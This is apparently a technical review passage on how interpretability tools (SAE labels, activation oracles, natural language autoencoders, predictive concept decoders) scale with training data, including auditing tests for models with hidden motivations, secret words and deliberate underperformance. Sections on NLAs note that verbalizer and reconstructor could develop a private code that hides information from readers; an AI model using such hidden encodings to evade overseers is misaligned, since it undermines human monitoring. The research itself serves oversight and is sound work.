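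Researchers could separate the explainer's effect from the scorer's by having a weak and a strong explainer label the same latents, then scoring both sets of labels with a weak and a strong scorer. If the strong explainer's labels scored higher with both scorers, including on the harder passages, they would almost certainly be better. If only the stronger scorer raised the scores, the labels would be no better, though the measurement might be more accurate. Paulo and colleagues changed the explainer and scorer separately, but they used random passages for comparison, which would hardly have revealed a stronger explainer's advantage in precision.

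Some latents also score low because the standard pipeline describes the text that activates a latent, when their effect on the model's output would be easier to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that led the model to produce words about reputation. It had no simple description in terms of the preceding text, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. So they strengthened each latent while the model was writing and tested whether a scorer could match the resulting text to a label for the latent's effect. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones. In a more capable model, the computation that activates a latent may become too complicated to summarise while its effect on the output stays simple. For such latents, changing what the explainer looks at could help more than using a larger explainer.

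## How do question-answering decoders improve with more training data?

Li and colleagues trained their explainers on a single task, writing a label for a latent. A question-answering decoder has to handle any question about any activation, so researchers can expand its training data with more examples of the same task or with new kinds of task. Most experiments so far have done both at once, which makes it hard to tell which helped.

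### Putting an activation into a prompt

Patchscopes, an early method of this kind, inserts an activation at a placeholder token in an ordinary model's prompt, with no additional training. The model can extract some information from the activation, but it has never processed a middle-layer activation in that position, which limits the quality of its answers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that LatentQA addresses this by training the decoder on the task itself.

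Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, replaced the placeholder's own vector with the activation. Karvonen and colleagues instead add the activation to that vector, after the decoder's second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the decoder's vector at the placeholder, v is the activation, and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20). The formula then adds (0, 5) to h, giving (3, 9).

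An activation of (0, 200) would give the same result. The decoder can therefore take activations from any layer, differences between two activations, or the directions of SAE latents without anyone rescaling them first. But it doesn't receive any information carried only by an activation's length.

Karvonen and colleagues gave up replacement because the vectors at the placeholder positions grew during training until they were 20 times too large with insertion after the first layer and 100,000 times too large with insertion after the second. For Llama-3.3-70B, inserting after the first layer instead of the second lowered scores on three tests by 1% to 11%. Some of the gains from more training data are no bigger than that, so results from decoders with different designs shouldn't be combined into one scaling curve.

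### Where the answers come from

Training a decoder to answer questions requires correct answers, but nobody can look up the correct description of an activation. Pan and colleagues got around this by controlling the text that the interpreted model reads. A language model writes an instruction that should put some property into the activations, along with questions and answers about that property. In an example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce, a user asks the model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. The decoder then has to say how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions such paradoxes.

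The activations can come from the instruction or only from the conversation after it. In the second case, the decoder has to find information about the instruction in later tokens.

These answers are only right if the interpreted model took in the instruction and still represents it at the chosen layer. Otherwise, training rewards the decoder for reporting something that the activation doesn't contain, which teaches it to guess. More broadly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that researchers can only train such decoders on questions whose answers they can obtain, so the training data stay narrow and the decoder has to generalise a long way to the questions an auditor cares about.

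Pan and colleagues tested the effect of scale by training on a quarter, a half and all of their 16,732 examples, and by using models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Three amounts of data spanning a factor of four can show whether more data helps, but not whether the gains are levelling off. The decoder starts as a copy of the interpreted model, so the comparison between models changes both the decoder's capability and the size of the model it interprets.

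### A million examples

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on about a million examples, or 65 million tokens, of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions (from LatentQA) | 64,000 | A sentence or so, such as a description of the assistant's tone |
| Classification, from seven datasets | 336,000 | Yes or no, for example on whether a statement is true |
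| Context prediction | 600,000 | Up to 50 tokens that came before or after the activations |

The first task yields more examples than LatentQA contains, presumably because one conversation can supply activations from several places. Context prediction is the easiest task to scale because its examples are practically unlimited.

Small choices in preparing the data affected what the oracle learned. Many of the classification tasks are easy if the oracle gets the activations for a whole passage, because it can recover the words and classify them. Two-thirds of the classification examples therefore contain a single activation. Its position varies by a few tokens, because oracles trained on a fixed position generalised badly.

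The team trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, then tested most of them on fine-tuned versions of those models, which the oracles had never seen. Comparing the four does not isolate the effect of model size, because the tests and training setups varied. For example, the hidden-word test used Gemma, while a test about secret instructions used Llama. The Haiku oracle also differed from the others in almost every detail. It replaced vectors instead of adding to them, updated all of the decoder's weights instead of a LoRA add-on, and used activations from a single layer.

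### More examples or more variety?

The main experiment compared an untrained model with oracles trained on one, two and all three tasks. The oracle trained on all three did best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. If the three training mixtures were equally good and the tests independent, a result this strong would occur by chance about once in 1,800 tries (own arithmetic). The tests were not independent, because several used the same oracle, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

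The difficulty is that the amount of data grew along with its variety. Going by the size of each dataset, the steps were as follows:

| Training data | Kinds of task | Examples | Growth from the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions | 1 | 64,000 | – |
| With classification added | 2 | 400,000 | 6.3 times |
| With context prediction added | 3 | 1,000,000 | 2.5 times |

To separate the effect of more data from that of the added task, Karvonen and colleagues trained another oracle for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples drawn at random from the full mixture. Context prediction made up 60% of these, so only about 160,000 examples (own arithmetic) resembled the test questions, compared with 400,000 for the oracle trained on only the first two tasks. The new oracle still did better on most measures, so the benefit of adding context prediction outweighed the loss of those examples.

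This is good evidence for variety, but the two oracles were trained on different amounts of answer text. The answer in a classification example is one word, yes or no, while the answer in a context-prediction example averages 25 tokens. The 240,000 context-prediction examples in the smaller mixture therefore contain about 6 million answer tokens, compared with about a third of a million in all 336,000 classification examples (own arithmetic). The extra text could explain some of the apparent benefit of variety. A fairer test would hold the number of answer tokens constant.

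The comparison between 400,000 and a million examples of the full mixture is easier to interpret because the task proportions stay the same. The larger set gave the best results overall, but it also meant more training steps, so the gain could come from longer training as well as from new data. Koriagin and colleagues separated these two effects for SAEs by repeating a smaller set of activations for the same number of steps, and the same could be done for oracles.

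The added data helped some models much more than others. For Gemma and Llama, an oracle trained only on questions about instructions was competitive on the tests of hidden knowledge. For Qwen3-8B, the same training gave poor results, and adding the other two tasks improved them greatly. On PersonaQA, a test of facts about fictional people that the model learned in fine-tuning, accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. The Haiku oracle scored 35%, but its scores with different training mixtures were all within error of one another.

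Larger mixtures also made scores less sensitive to the learning rate. When trained only on the questions about instructions, Gemma's oracle scored 91% at the best learning rate and 65% at the second-best on a test of whether the model had learned its user's gender. With the full mixture, scores hardly changed across most learning rates. If the same learning rate is used for every amount of data, scores could therefore rise with more data partly because a poor learning rate hurts training on smaller datasets more. Tuning the learning rate separately for each amount of data would remove this effect.

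The choice of input can matter as much as the training data. An oracle trained only on questions about instructions found the secret word in the Taboo test 4.4% of the time when given the activations for the whole prompt, but 21.6% of the time when given only the activation at the start of the assistant's turn. The oracle trained on the full data mixture scored about the same, 21%, from the whole prompt. It also did better from a single activation, so the extra data still helped, but testing only one kind of input would give a misleading idea of how much.

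Adding a fourth kind of task did not bring the same benefit. Karvonen and colleagues labelled SAE latents for Qwen3-8B and kept about 45,000 labels with high detection scores. They trained oracles to explain the latents' directions and to answer yes-or-no questions about them. The results were mixed and the labels had cost about $1,000, so they left these tasks out. Variety seems to help when a new task trains the oracle to do something that the other tasks don't, but nobody has a rule for predicting which tasks will do so.

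### When more context prediction made an oracle worse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the widest range of data in any of these experiments. They trained copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce up to 50 tokens preceding an activation, using between 16,000 and 3 million sequences, a nearly 190-fold range. Then they fine-tuned each copy on the same LatentQA questions.

The resulting oracles were often competitive with ones that started from an NLA. But on one test, CoT Hints, the oracles trained on 2 million and 3 million sequences tried to reproduce the preceding text rather than answer the question, as they had learned to do in the first stage. The question-answering stage had evidently been too weak to override that training.

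This is consistent with the gains from context prediction in the mixed training. Karvonen and colleagues trained on all their tasks together, and two in every five examples were questions about instructions or classification. The Opus oracles were trained on one task for a long time before they were trained on any questions. Mixing the tasks, or adding more questions as the context-prediction data grow, might well prevent the failure, although neither group tested that with millions of sequences. The result does mean that adding only the data that are easiest to produce is not a safe way to scale an oracle.

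Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. On a test about why a model had deliberately done badly, for example, asking openly for the reason gave a different score from asking whether the reason was ethical concern. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question for each of their tests of hidden knowledge and reported the one that did better on separate validation prompts. Choosing on separate prompts keeps the comparison fair, but a difference of a few points between two oracles could still depend on the wording. Averaging over many wordings would show whether an oracle had improved in general or only on one form of question.

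### Vague answers, invented answers and copied text

People who have tried the public oracles on new tasks have found them hard to use. One group of researchers put 77 questions to an oracle for Qwen3-32B while the model was solving problems in mathematics, logic and physics. A language model rated about half of the oracle's answers vague or generic. An auditor learns very little from an answer such as "the model is unsure about a step in its calculation", because it is true of many moments in many solutions.

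Further training may teach the oracle to give vaguer answers, which would raise its measured accuracy if the grader accepts anything compatible with the truth. Grading each answer a second time, against the truth about a different activation from a similar problem, would reveal this. Specific answers should score far worse on the wrong activation, while vague ones will score about the same.

Multiple-choice questions are another way to force a specific answer. On 15 questions about why Qwen3-32B was changing course in its reasoning, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, while a language model that saw only the few words at that point was right 47% of the time. The difference is about three questions, which is far too few to show which is better.

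Oracles also confidently make up answers. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one of the Opus oracles answered that the user had picked a name because it was memorable, which had nothing to do with the case. In another test, researchers asked the Qwen oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems before the model had written them. The oracle kept outputting "10" and "12", even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

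Guessing common answers would earn an oracle points on any test where some answers recur. In PersonaQA, three to five of the 100 fictional people often share an attribute, such as a favourite food. An oracle that named the same food every time would be right about 3% to 5% of the time, which is roughly the untrained model's score. With more training data, an oracle may get better at guessing common answers without getting better at reading activations.

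The remedy is to run the same trained oracle with no activations, or with activations from another prompt, and count only the accuracy above that baseline. The baseline must be remeasured for each amount of training data, because training changes how the decoder answers without activations. For example, Qwen models avoid certain politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, but when researchers asked a Qwen oracle about them, it gave the facts more readily without activations than with them. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the decoder's own restrictions, so its answers came from knowledge it already had. Researchers who compared the oracle only with the Qwen model before fine-tuning would have attributed those answers to the activations.

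Text inversion is the most serious of the three problems, because context prediction trains oracles to recover the surrounding text. An oracle's score could therefore rise with more context-prediction data even if the oracle learned nothing about what the interpreted model computed from the text.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raised this concern and introduced PersonaQA to test for it. The decoder gets activations from a prompt that contains only a person's name. The facts about that person exist only in the fine-tuned model's weights, so recovering the prompt's text doesn't help the decoder answer. On the original version of the test, decoders trained with LatentQA did only slightly better than chance, and the difference was not statistically significant.

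A second control keeps the words the same but changes the information the model is given. Researchers took 54 short passages, such as "That means we only need to", from Qwen3-32B's solutions to math problems. Each passage could follow either a complete problem or one with a necessary measurement missing. An oracle that reads the model's state should be able to distinguish the two versions, but it classified both the same way for 53 of the 54 passages.

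In a related test, they changed an earlier step in the reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, but they kept the words at the probed position the same. The oracle sometimes updated its answer correctly, but each time the answer repeated a keyword from just before the probed words.

Other results suggest the oracle can read more than nearby words. The same researchers added a direction for pirate-like speech to Qwen's activations, too weakly to change its writing noticeably. A language model given the text detected no difference, but the oracle did. An added direction is probably easier to detect than a conclusion the model reached by itself, so this success doesn't carry over to harder questions. All of these tests used oracles trained on a single mixture, so they can't show whether the faults shrink or grow with more data.

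### The replies, and newer ways to train

Karvonen and colleagues respond to the text-inversion argument by testing on their own version of PersonaQA, because the original data are not public. They shuffled the attributes among the people so that a name such as Ahmed Hassan gives no clue to a favourite food or sport. The open models' rise from 5% to 14% was measured on this version.

They argue that 14% is a better result than it seems. In a related dataset, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations reached only 25%. The fine-tuned models' own knowledge was also fragile. The models answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time, but got only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts right, which is near chance.

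The Taboo test supports the same reply because its secret word never appears in the text. Scores on both tests rose as the training mixture grew, at least for Qwen3-8B, and text inversion cannot explain that rise. Text inversion could still plausibly explain part of the improvement on ordinary classification tasks, where the answer is in the text.

They largely agree with the other criticisms. They write that the oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express doubt. They also warn that each of their test models had learned one narrow behaviour, so success on these models may not carry over to models whose training changed many things at once.

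Some practical tasks may not need an oracle. In an informal trial, Qwen3-8B described a film and got three of fourteen details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen follow-up questions worked about as well.

To address these faults, they suggest training on more self-supervised tasks like context prediction, more varied questions, conversations with several turns, and text that the interpreted model wrote. They also mention reinforcement learning, which could in principle reward an oracle for answering "I don't know" when it can't determine the answer.

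In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead started from an NLA's verbalizer, which has already learned to describe activations, and fine-tuned it to answer questions. It always did better than a copy of Opus 4.6 trained directly on the questions. But further NLA training did not steadily improve the oracle, and starting with context prediction often worked as well with less compute. They don't currently consider an NLA the most practical starting point. They attribute the oracles' fabrications and sensitivity to wording partly to using one narrow set of questions, and suggest using more varied questions or mixing question answering into the NLA's training.

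### Is there a scaling law for oracles?

None of the three groups fitted one. Their experiments cover the following ranges:

| Experiment | Amounts of data | Range | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 3 | 4 times | – |
| Karvonen and colleagues, adding tasks | 3 | 16 times | The variety of tasks |
| Karvonen and colleagues, fixed proportions | 2 | 2.5 times | – |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | From 16,000 to 3 million sequences | Nearly 190 times | The balance between context prediction and questions |

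The third row is the closest to a clean measurement for activation oracles, but it has only two data points. Suppose an oracle gets 80% of questions wrong and more data could eventually remove all of these errors. Growing the dataset by 2.5 times, as in the experiment, would lower the error by 7 percentage points with a scaling exponent of 0.1 and by 13 with an exponent of 0.2 (own arithmetic). That 6-point difference is smaller than the effect of rewording a question. Yet over a thousandfold increase in data, the first exponent would leave half of the errors and the second a quarter.

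The Opus experiment covers a wide enough range to fit a power law with a constant, but its curve is the wrong kind. Such a law describes an error that keeps falling, whereas the largest runs failed in a new way on CoT Hints. The error in predicting the surrounding text might follow the law more smoothly, but it would only measure how well an oracle recovers text.

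## How do natural language autoencoders improve with more training?

Anthropic trains a natural language autoencoder (NLA) by scoring each description of an activation on how accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. Training can therefore use any text that the interpreted model can process, without the questions with known answers that an activation oracle needs.

Reconstruction improves fairly predictably with more training, but the evidence on whether the descriptions also become more accurate is much less encouraging.

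### Training step by step

For an activation h and the verbalizer's description z, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbalizer and the reconstructor to minimise the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. They first scale every activation to length 1. A description that would fit any passage earns a poor score, because the reconstructor can't tell from it which activation to produce. But nothing in the formula requires the text to be true, or even readable.

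The verbalizer and reconstructor first train on written summaries, a stage called a warm start. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped this stage, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. To create the summaries, they cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict the next words. For a passage on Korean history that stopped partway through "Joseon", Claude noted that the dynasty's name had to be completed. Claude saw only the text, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

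The verbalizer then learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying several outputs and making the better ones more likely. Suppose it writes four descriptions of one activation, with reconstruction errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 (invented numbers). The average error is 0.4, so training makes the last description more likely and the first less likely. Each training step also updates the reconstructor on the same descriptions by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring each prediction closer to the true activation.

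A penalty also keeps the verbalizer's word choice close to what it was after the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* emphasises that the warm start and this penalty, not the reconstruction score, keep the text in fluent English.

Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLAs for 500 steps, using 256 activations per step and eight descriptions per activation. That works out to 128,000 activations and about a million descriptions per run.

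### What the logarithmic trend implies

The FVE of the Claude NLAs rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training steps and ended between 0.6 and 0.8. On such a line, each doubling adds the same amount of FVE but takes as many steps as all the training before it. The table continues a line of this kind through two invented points, an FVE of 0.50 after 100 steps and 0.70 after 800:

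| Training steps | FVE | Share of the remaining error removed by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | – |
| 200 | 0.57 | 13% |
| 400 | 0.63 | 15% |
| 800 | 0.70 | 18% |
| 1,600 | 0.77 | 22% |
| 3,200 | 0.83 | 29% |
| 6,400 | 0.90 | 40% |
| 12,800 | 0.97 | 67% |
| 25,600 | 1.03 | impossible |

The last column shows why the line has to flatten long before it reaches 1. Under a power law, each doubling removes the same share of the removable error. For the line to stay straight, each doubling would have to remove a larger share than the one before, even though an NLA presumably starts with the content that is easiest to put into words. A description of a few hundred tokens also can't specify thousands of numbers exactly.

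Independent runs on open models end at similar FVEs. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports that an NLA started reinforcement learning at an FVE of 0.53 and converged at about 0.78 after 800 steps. An NLA that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71. The two runs used different models and layers, so the gap between their final FVEs doesn't show which recipe is better.

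Two runs give a rough idea of how much more data helps. Anthropic's NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.75 with 100,000 documents. Independent researchers using the same code reached 0.70 with 20,000 documents, and they attribute the difference to the amount of data. If every fivefold increase added another 0.05, going from 0.75 to 0.85 would take 25 times as many documents (own arithmetic). The larger run presumably also trained for more steps, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from more varied data and how much from longer training.

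A developer doesn't have to repeat all this training for every version of a model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs lose little FVE when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model they were trained on.

### Which abilities improve

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests to find out whether the descriptions become more informative. In each, they knew what the activations should contain. In one test, the model had read about 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to one option. The square was either always next to the correct option or always next to an incorrect one, and the NLA's text had to show which.

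NLA scores rose during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. Gains may be small because the activation lacks the information needed for the test, the test is noisy, or the information is hard to put into words. A language model that read the original passages would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests can measure progress within a training run but not whether an NLA reveals anything that the text doesn't.

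The NLA for Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models, did best on four of the five tests even though its FVE was lower throughout. Model size may not explain this result. All three NLAs used the same training data and a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, but they differed in the number of steps, the compute per step and other settings, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose for practical reasons. Opus may also represent the answers more clearly, in which case an equally good NLA would score higher on it. A controlled comparison would use the same recipe to train NLAs on several sizes of the same model family.

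Bazzani and Mossing followed the scores more closely during training. They trained four versions of an NLA on Qwen3-8B, three times each, and averaged the 12 runs. Every test they tracked improved dramatically in the first 100 steps. After that, the tests diverged:

| Change after step 100 | What the NLA had to reveal | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly kept rising | A secret word; a concept that researchers had added to the activations | Training rewards this information, and the NLA is still learning to report it |
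| Stayed flat | Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer; the age of a blog's author | The activations may contain little more |
| Fell | The method behind an answer in mathematics; the period in which a book was written | The information may not help reconstruction enough |

The declines are the most troubling result because reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that phrases more useful for reconstruction displace information that an auditor would want. Their descriptions could have at most 150 tokens, so anything new has to replace something else. If they are right, longer training would make the problem worse.

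Changing the verbalizer's input helped in some of these cases. On the book test, scores rose when the verbalizer also received a learned summary of the activations at earlier tokens. The standard NLA did better on six of the secret words when given an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had been trained only on layer 24. Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once made it more sensitive to information from early layers.

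The choice of layer also mattered for Claude. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on the Haiku 3.5 model with the hidden motivation, using a layer just before the middle. Its descriptions mentioned terms related to that motivation more often as training went on, apart from an unexplained spike about halfway through. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer covered some of the model's odd habits but not the motivation behind them.

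### False claims and worse writing

More training did not make the Claude NLAs' descriptions more accurate about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims about the preceding text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training. For the Opus NLA, about 64% of claims about general themes fitted the text, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. Most false claims were related to the passage. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the text never mentioned.

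Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training should favour true claims. But false claims related to the passage also contributed more to reconstruction than unrelated ones. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still indicates that the text is about Korean history, so training for reconstruction only weakly favours the correct name.

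Claims that appeared in a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared in only one, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for recurring themes.

Writing quality fell steadily during training, as one might expect when nothing rewards good writing. Some of the decline may come from using the logarithm of the reconstruction error in the reward. In informal tests without the logarithm, the models learned more slowly but wrote much better and more coherent text at the same FVE.

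Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding accuracy directly. Claude Opus 4.8 judged accuracy by comparing each description with the passage and its possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims but became vague. For example, one passage announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained for accuracy mentioned only an academic event involving Korean language or culture.

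Adding the reward only during 50 extra steps at the end of training worked much better. The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially, while the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to added concepts. This method can also only correct claims about the text, because the judge ignored claims about the model's internal state, which it could not check.

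### Hidden codes and copied text

An NLA could also achieve a high FVE with text that is useless to a reader. For instance, the two models might develop a private code in which sentence order carries information. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while FVE kept rising.

To look for codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured how much FVE the reconstructor lost:

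| Change to the description | Effect on FVE | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing, shuffling the points, or translating into French | Small drop | The drop did not grow |
| Removing contradictions, or shortening to two or three sentences | Substantial drop | The drop may have grown late in training |

The first row is fairly good evidence that the NLAs did not depend on exact words or their order. The changes in the second row remove information as well as wording, so a larger drop there doesn't imply a hidden code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think that enough further optimisation would probably produce one.

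These tests can also miss a code based on meaning. If a verbalizer described every recipe as a story about dogs, the reconstructor could learn to map "dogs" to "recipe". Reconstruction would then work just as well after the false description was translated into French.

Copying the input is another shortcut. The Claude NLAs sometimes quoted whole sentences from the text, though their descriptions, at under 500 tokens, were too short to copy all of it. But an NLA may not need to copy the whole passage. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8, and the longest stretch it copied averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. It still did about as well as the standard one on most of the auditing tests, so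 copying had not yet displaced much useful information.

### How much depends on the first summaries?

The warm start trains the verbalizer on Claude's guesses, so its later descriptions might preserve those guesses. In 2026, independent researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's released code and changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start.

Reinforcement learning removes text that doesn't help reconstruction, because it takes up space in a short description. The first experiment added the same sentence, a demand that Carthage be destroyed, to every summary. The sentence disappeared from the NLA's descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. Another experiment had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the summaries. Carthage appeared in 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end of training, two descriptions in a thousand mentioned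 Carthage, and neither expressed affection for it.

Then they asked Claude for false statements related to each passage. For an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages of the 14th century. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the NLA's claims about 1,000 new passages:

| Measure | Normal summaries | False summaries |
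|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor's FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims that fit the text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims that fit the text, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The values in the first row appear to measure reconstruction from Claude's summaries. In a later run with normal summaries, the round trip from activation to text and back scored only 0.35 at that stage.

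An NLA can therefore reconstruct activations almost as well with descriptions that are nearly all false. A few true words may supply most of the information needed for reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the passage correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B, deleting that paragraph from finished descriptions harmed reconstruction far more than deleting the other two. Alternatively, the false statements may vary with the passage in a way the reconstructor can learn, much like the dogs and recipes.

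In the independent study, the share of claims that fitted the text fell by nearly two-thirds during reinforcement learning, even with normal summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found no such decline for Claude. The independent study used a small, older model, less data and a different judge, any of which could explain the difference. The Opus NLA's descriptions were also far more accurate, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. FVE is therefore a poor way to judge which of two NLAs is more accurate. Nobody has repeated the experiment with false summaries on a model as capable as Opus.

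Another experiment suggests that reconstruction doesn't use much of the text. A researcher training NLAs on Qwen3-8B reduced the reward slightly for each token in a description. This penalty made the descriptions 28% shorter with no loss of FVE, and a larger one made them about 40% shorter while lowering FVE by only 0.015. Some of the reduction in length came from terser wording, so the figures don't measure how many claims were unnecessary. With the strongest penalty, the NLA usually wrote little more than the last few words of the input.

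### Recognising an activation without describing it

An independent researcher who developed nearly the same method found a similar gap between reconstruction and description. He worked with Qwen3-8B, used questions and context prediction instead of summaries for the warm start, and then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning. When he converted a description back into an activation and compared it with 1,000 originals, the closest match was the right one 95.7% of the time.

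The descriptions were much less reliable. In one passage, Alice gave apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles. A language model that read only the descriptions classified passages as positive or negative with 72.5% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for a simple classifier trained on the activations. On 50 arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, the description never contained the exact answer and gave the right first digit only 52% of the time, while a simple classifier found that digit in the activation every time. Training for reconstruction had evidently rewarded the decoder for descriptions that distinguished activations from one another, even if they left out information the activations contained.

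The central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* is that good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but not that it correctly explains what the activation does. The paper argues that a better test is to change the model's internal state and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The NLA's text mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in that text and steered the model with the difference, as they had with "rabbit" and "mouse". Opus then gave odd numbers more often, and the increase was larger than when they added a random direction. This shows that the text had picked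 up something that affects the model's choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions and a tendency towards certain answers would all respond to the edit in the same way, so the state could still be any of these. Repeating edits like this at several stages of training would measure improvement without relying on FVE.

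## How do dictionaries and decoders compare when tested side by side?

Few studies have given dictionaries and decoders the same task. Huang and colleagues came closest to a matched scaling experiment. Their predictive concept decoder (PCD) combines an SAE-like encoder with a question-answering decoder. They compared the PCD's concepts with SAE latents, and its answers with those of a decoder that receives the whole activation.

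### The same text with two training goals

The PCD's encoder has almost the same form as an SAE:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

Here a is the activation, and W_emb turns the scores of the 16 active concepts (out of 32,768) into a vector a′. Training an SAE brings a′ closer to a. A PCD instead passes a′ to the decoder, and training improves the decoder's predictions of the text that follows.

Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens and divided each into three equal parts. The interpreted model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, processed the first two parts. The encoder took the layer 15 activations for the middle part, and the decoder, a copy of Llama with a LoRA add-on, had to predict the last part. The encoder never receives the text or question that the decoder must respond to, so it must learn concepts that are useful for many texts and questions.

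PCDs were trained on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens, and TopK SAEs were trained on the same text. Each dictionary was scored by simulation, using the labels of 400 randomly chosen concepts.

With fewer than 36 million tokens, the PCD's concepts scored higher than the latents of SAEs with k = 16 or k = 50. With more text, the SAEs with k = 50 overtook the PCD, whose scores began to level off at around 100 million tokens. At k = 16, the two methods improved at similar rates. The SAEs that overtook the PCD had about three times as many active latents for a person to read. In preliminary tests, a larger k did not help the PCD in the same way.

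Both methods had the same text, token budgets and labelling test, but training a PCD takes about five times as much compute per token, including the compute for producing the activations (by this report's arithmetic, which ignores the fixed prompt before each passage). With the compute that a PCD needs for 18 million tokens, an SAE could train on about 90 million. At equal compute, the SAE with k = 50 would probably have led throughout. However, training a PCD also produces a decoder that can answer questions.

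All these budgets are small for an SAE. Gao and colleagues found that dictionaries of similar width needed billions of tokens to converge, so the SAEs here were probably still improving at 144 million tokens.

### Why the PCD's scores level off

Unlike an SAE, a PCD has a learned decoder, predicts text instead of activations, and uses later tokens instead of the current ones. To find out which difference causes the plateau, Huang and colleagues trained two intermediate kinds of SAE. Both put the reconstructed activation back into Llama and minimise the resulting change in its predictions, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.

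| Dictionary | What training aims for | Auto-interp score with more text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | The same activation | Keeps rising, and gains a lot from k = 50 |
| KL SAE, current tokens | The same predictions at these tokens | Levels off |
| KL SAE, later tokens | The same predictions at the next 16 tokens | Levels off |
| PCD | Correct predictions of the next 16 tokens | Levels off |

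The KL SAE for current tokens has no learned decoder and doesn't look ahead, yet its scores also level off, which suggests that the goal of predicting outputs is the cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that this goal may be too easy and therefore provide less to learn from. Good predictions may need only part of the information in an activation, while reconstruction needs all of it.

If this explanation is right, adding more web text won't move the plateau, but a harder prediction task might. Training the PCD to match Llama's own next-word probabilities, instead of predicting the word that actually followed, made the plateau come even earlier.

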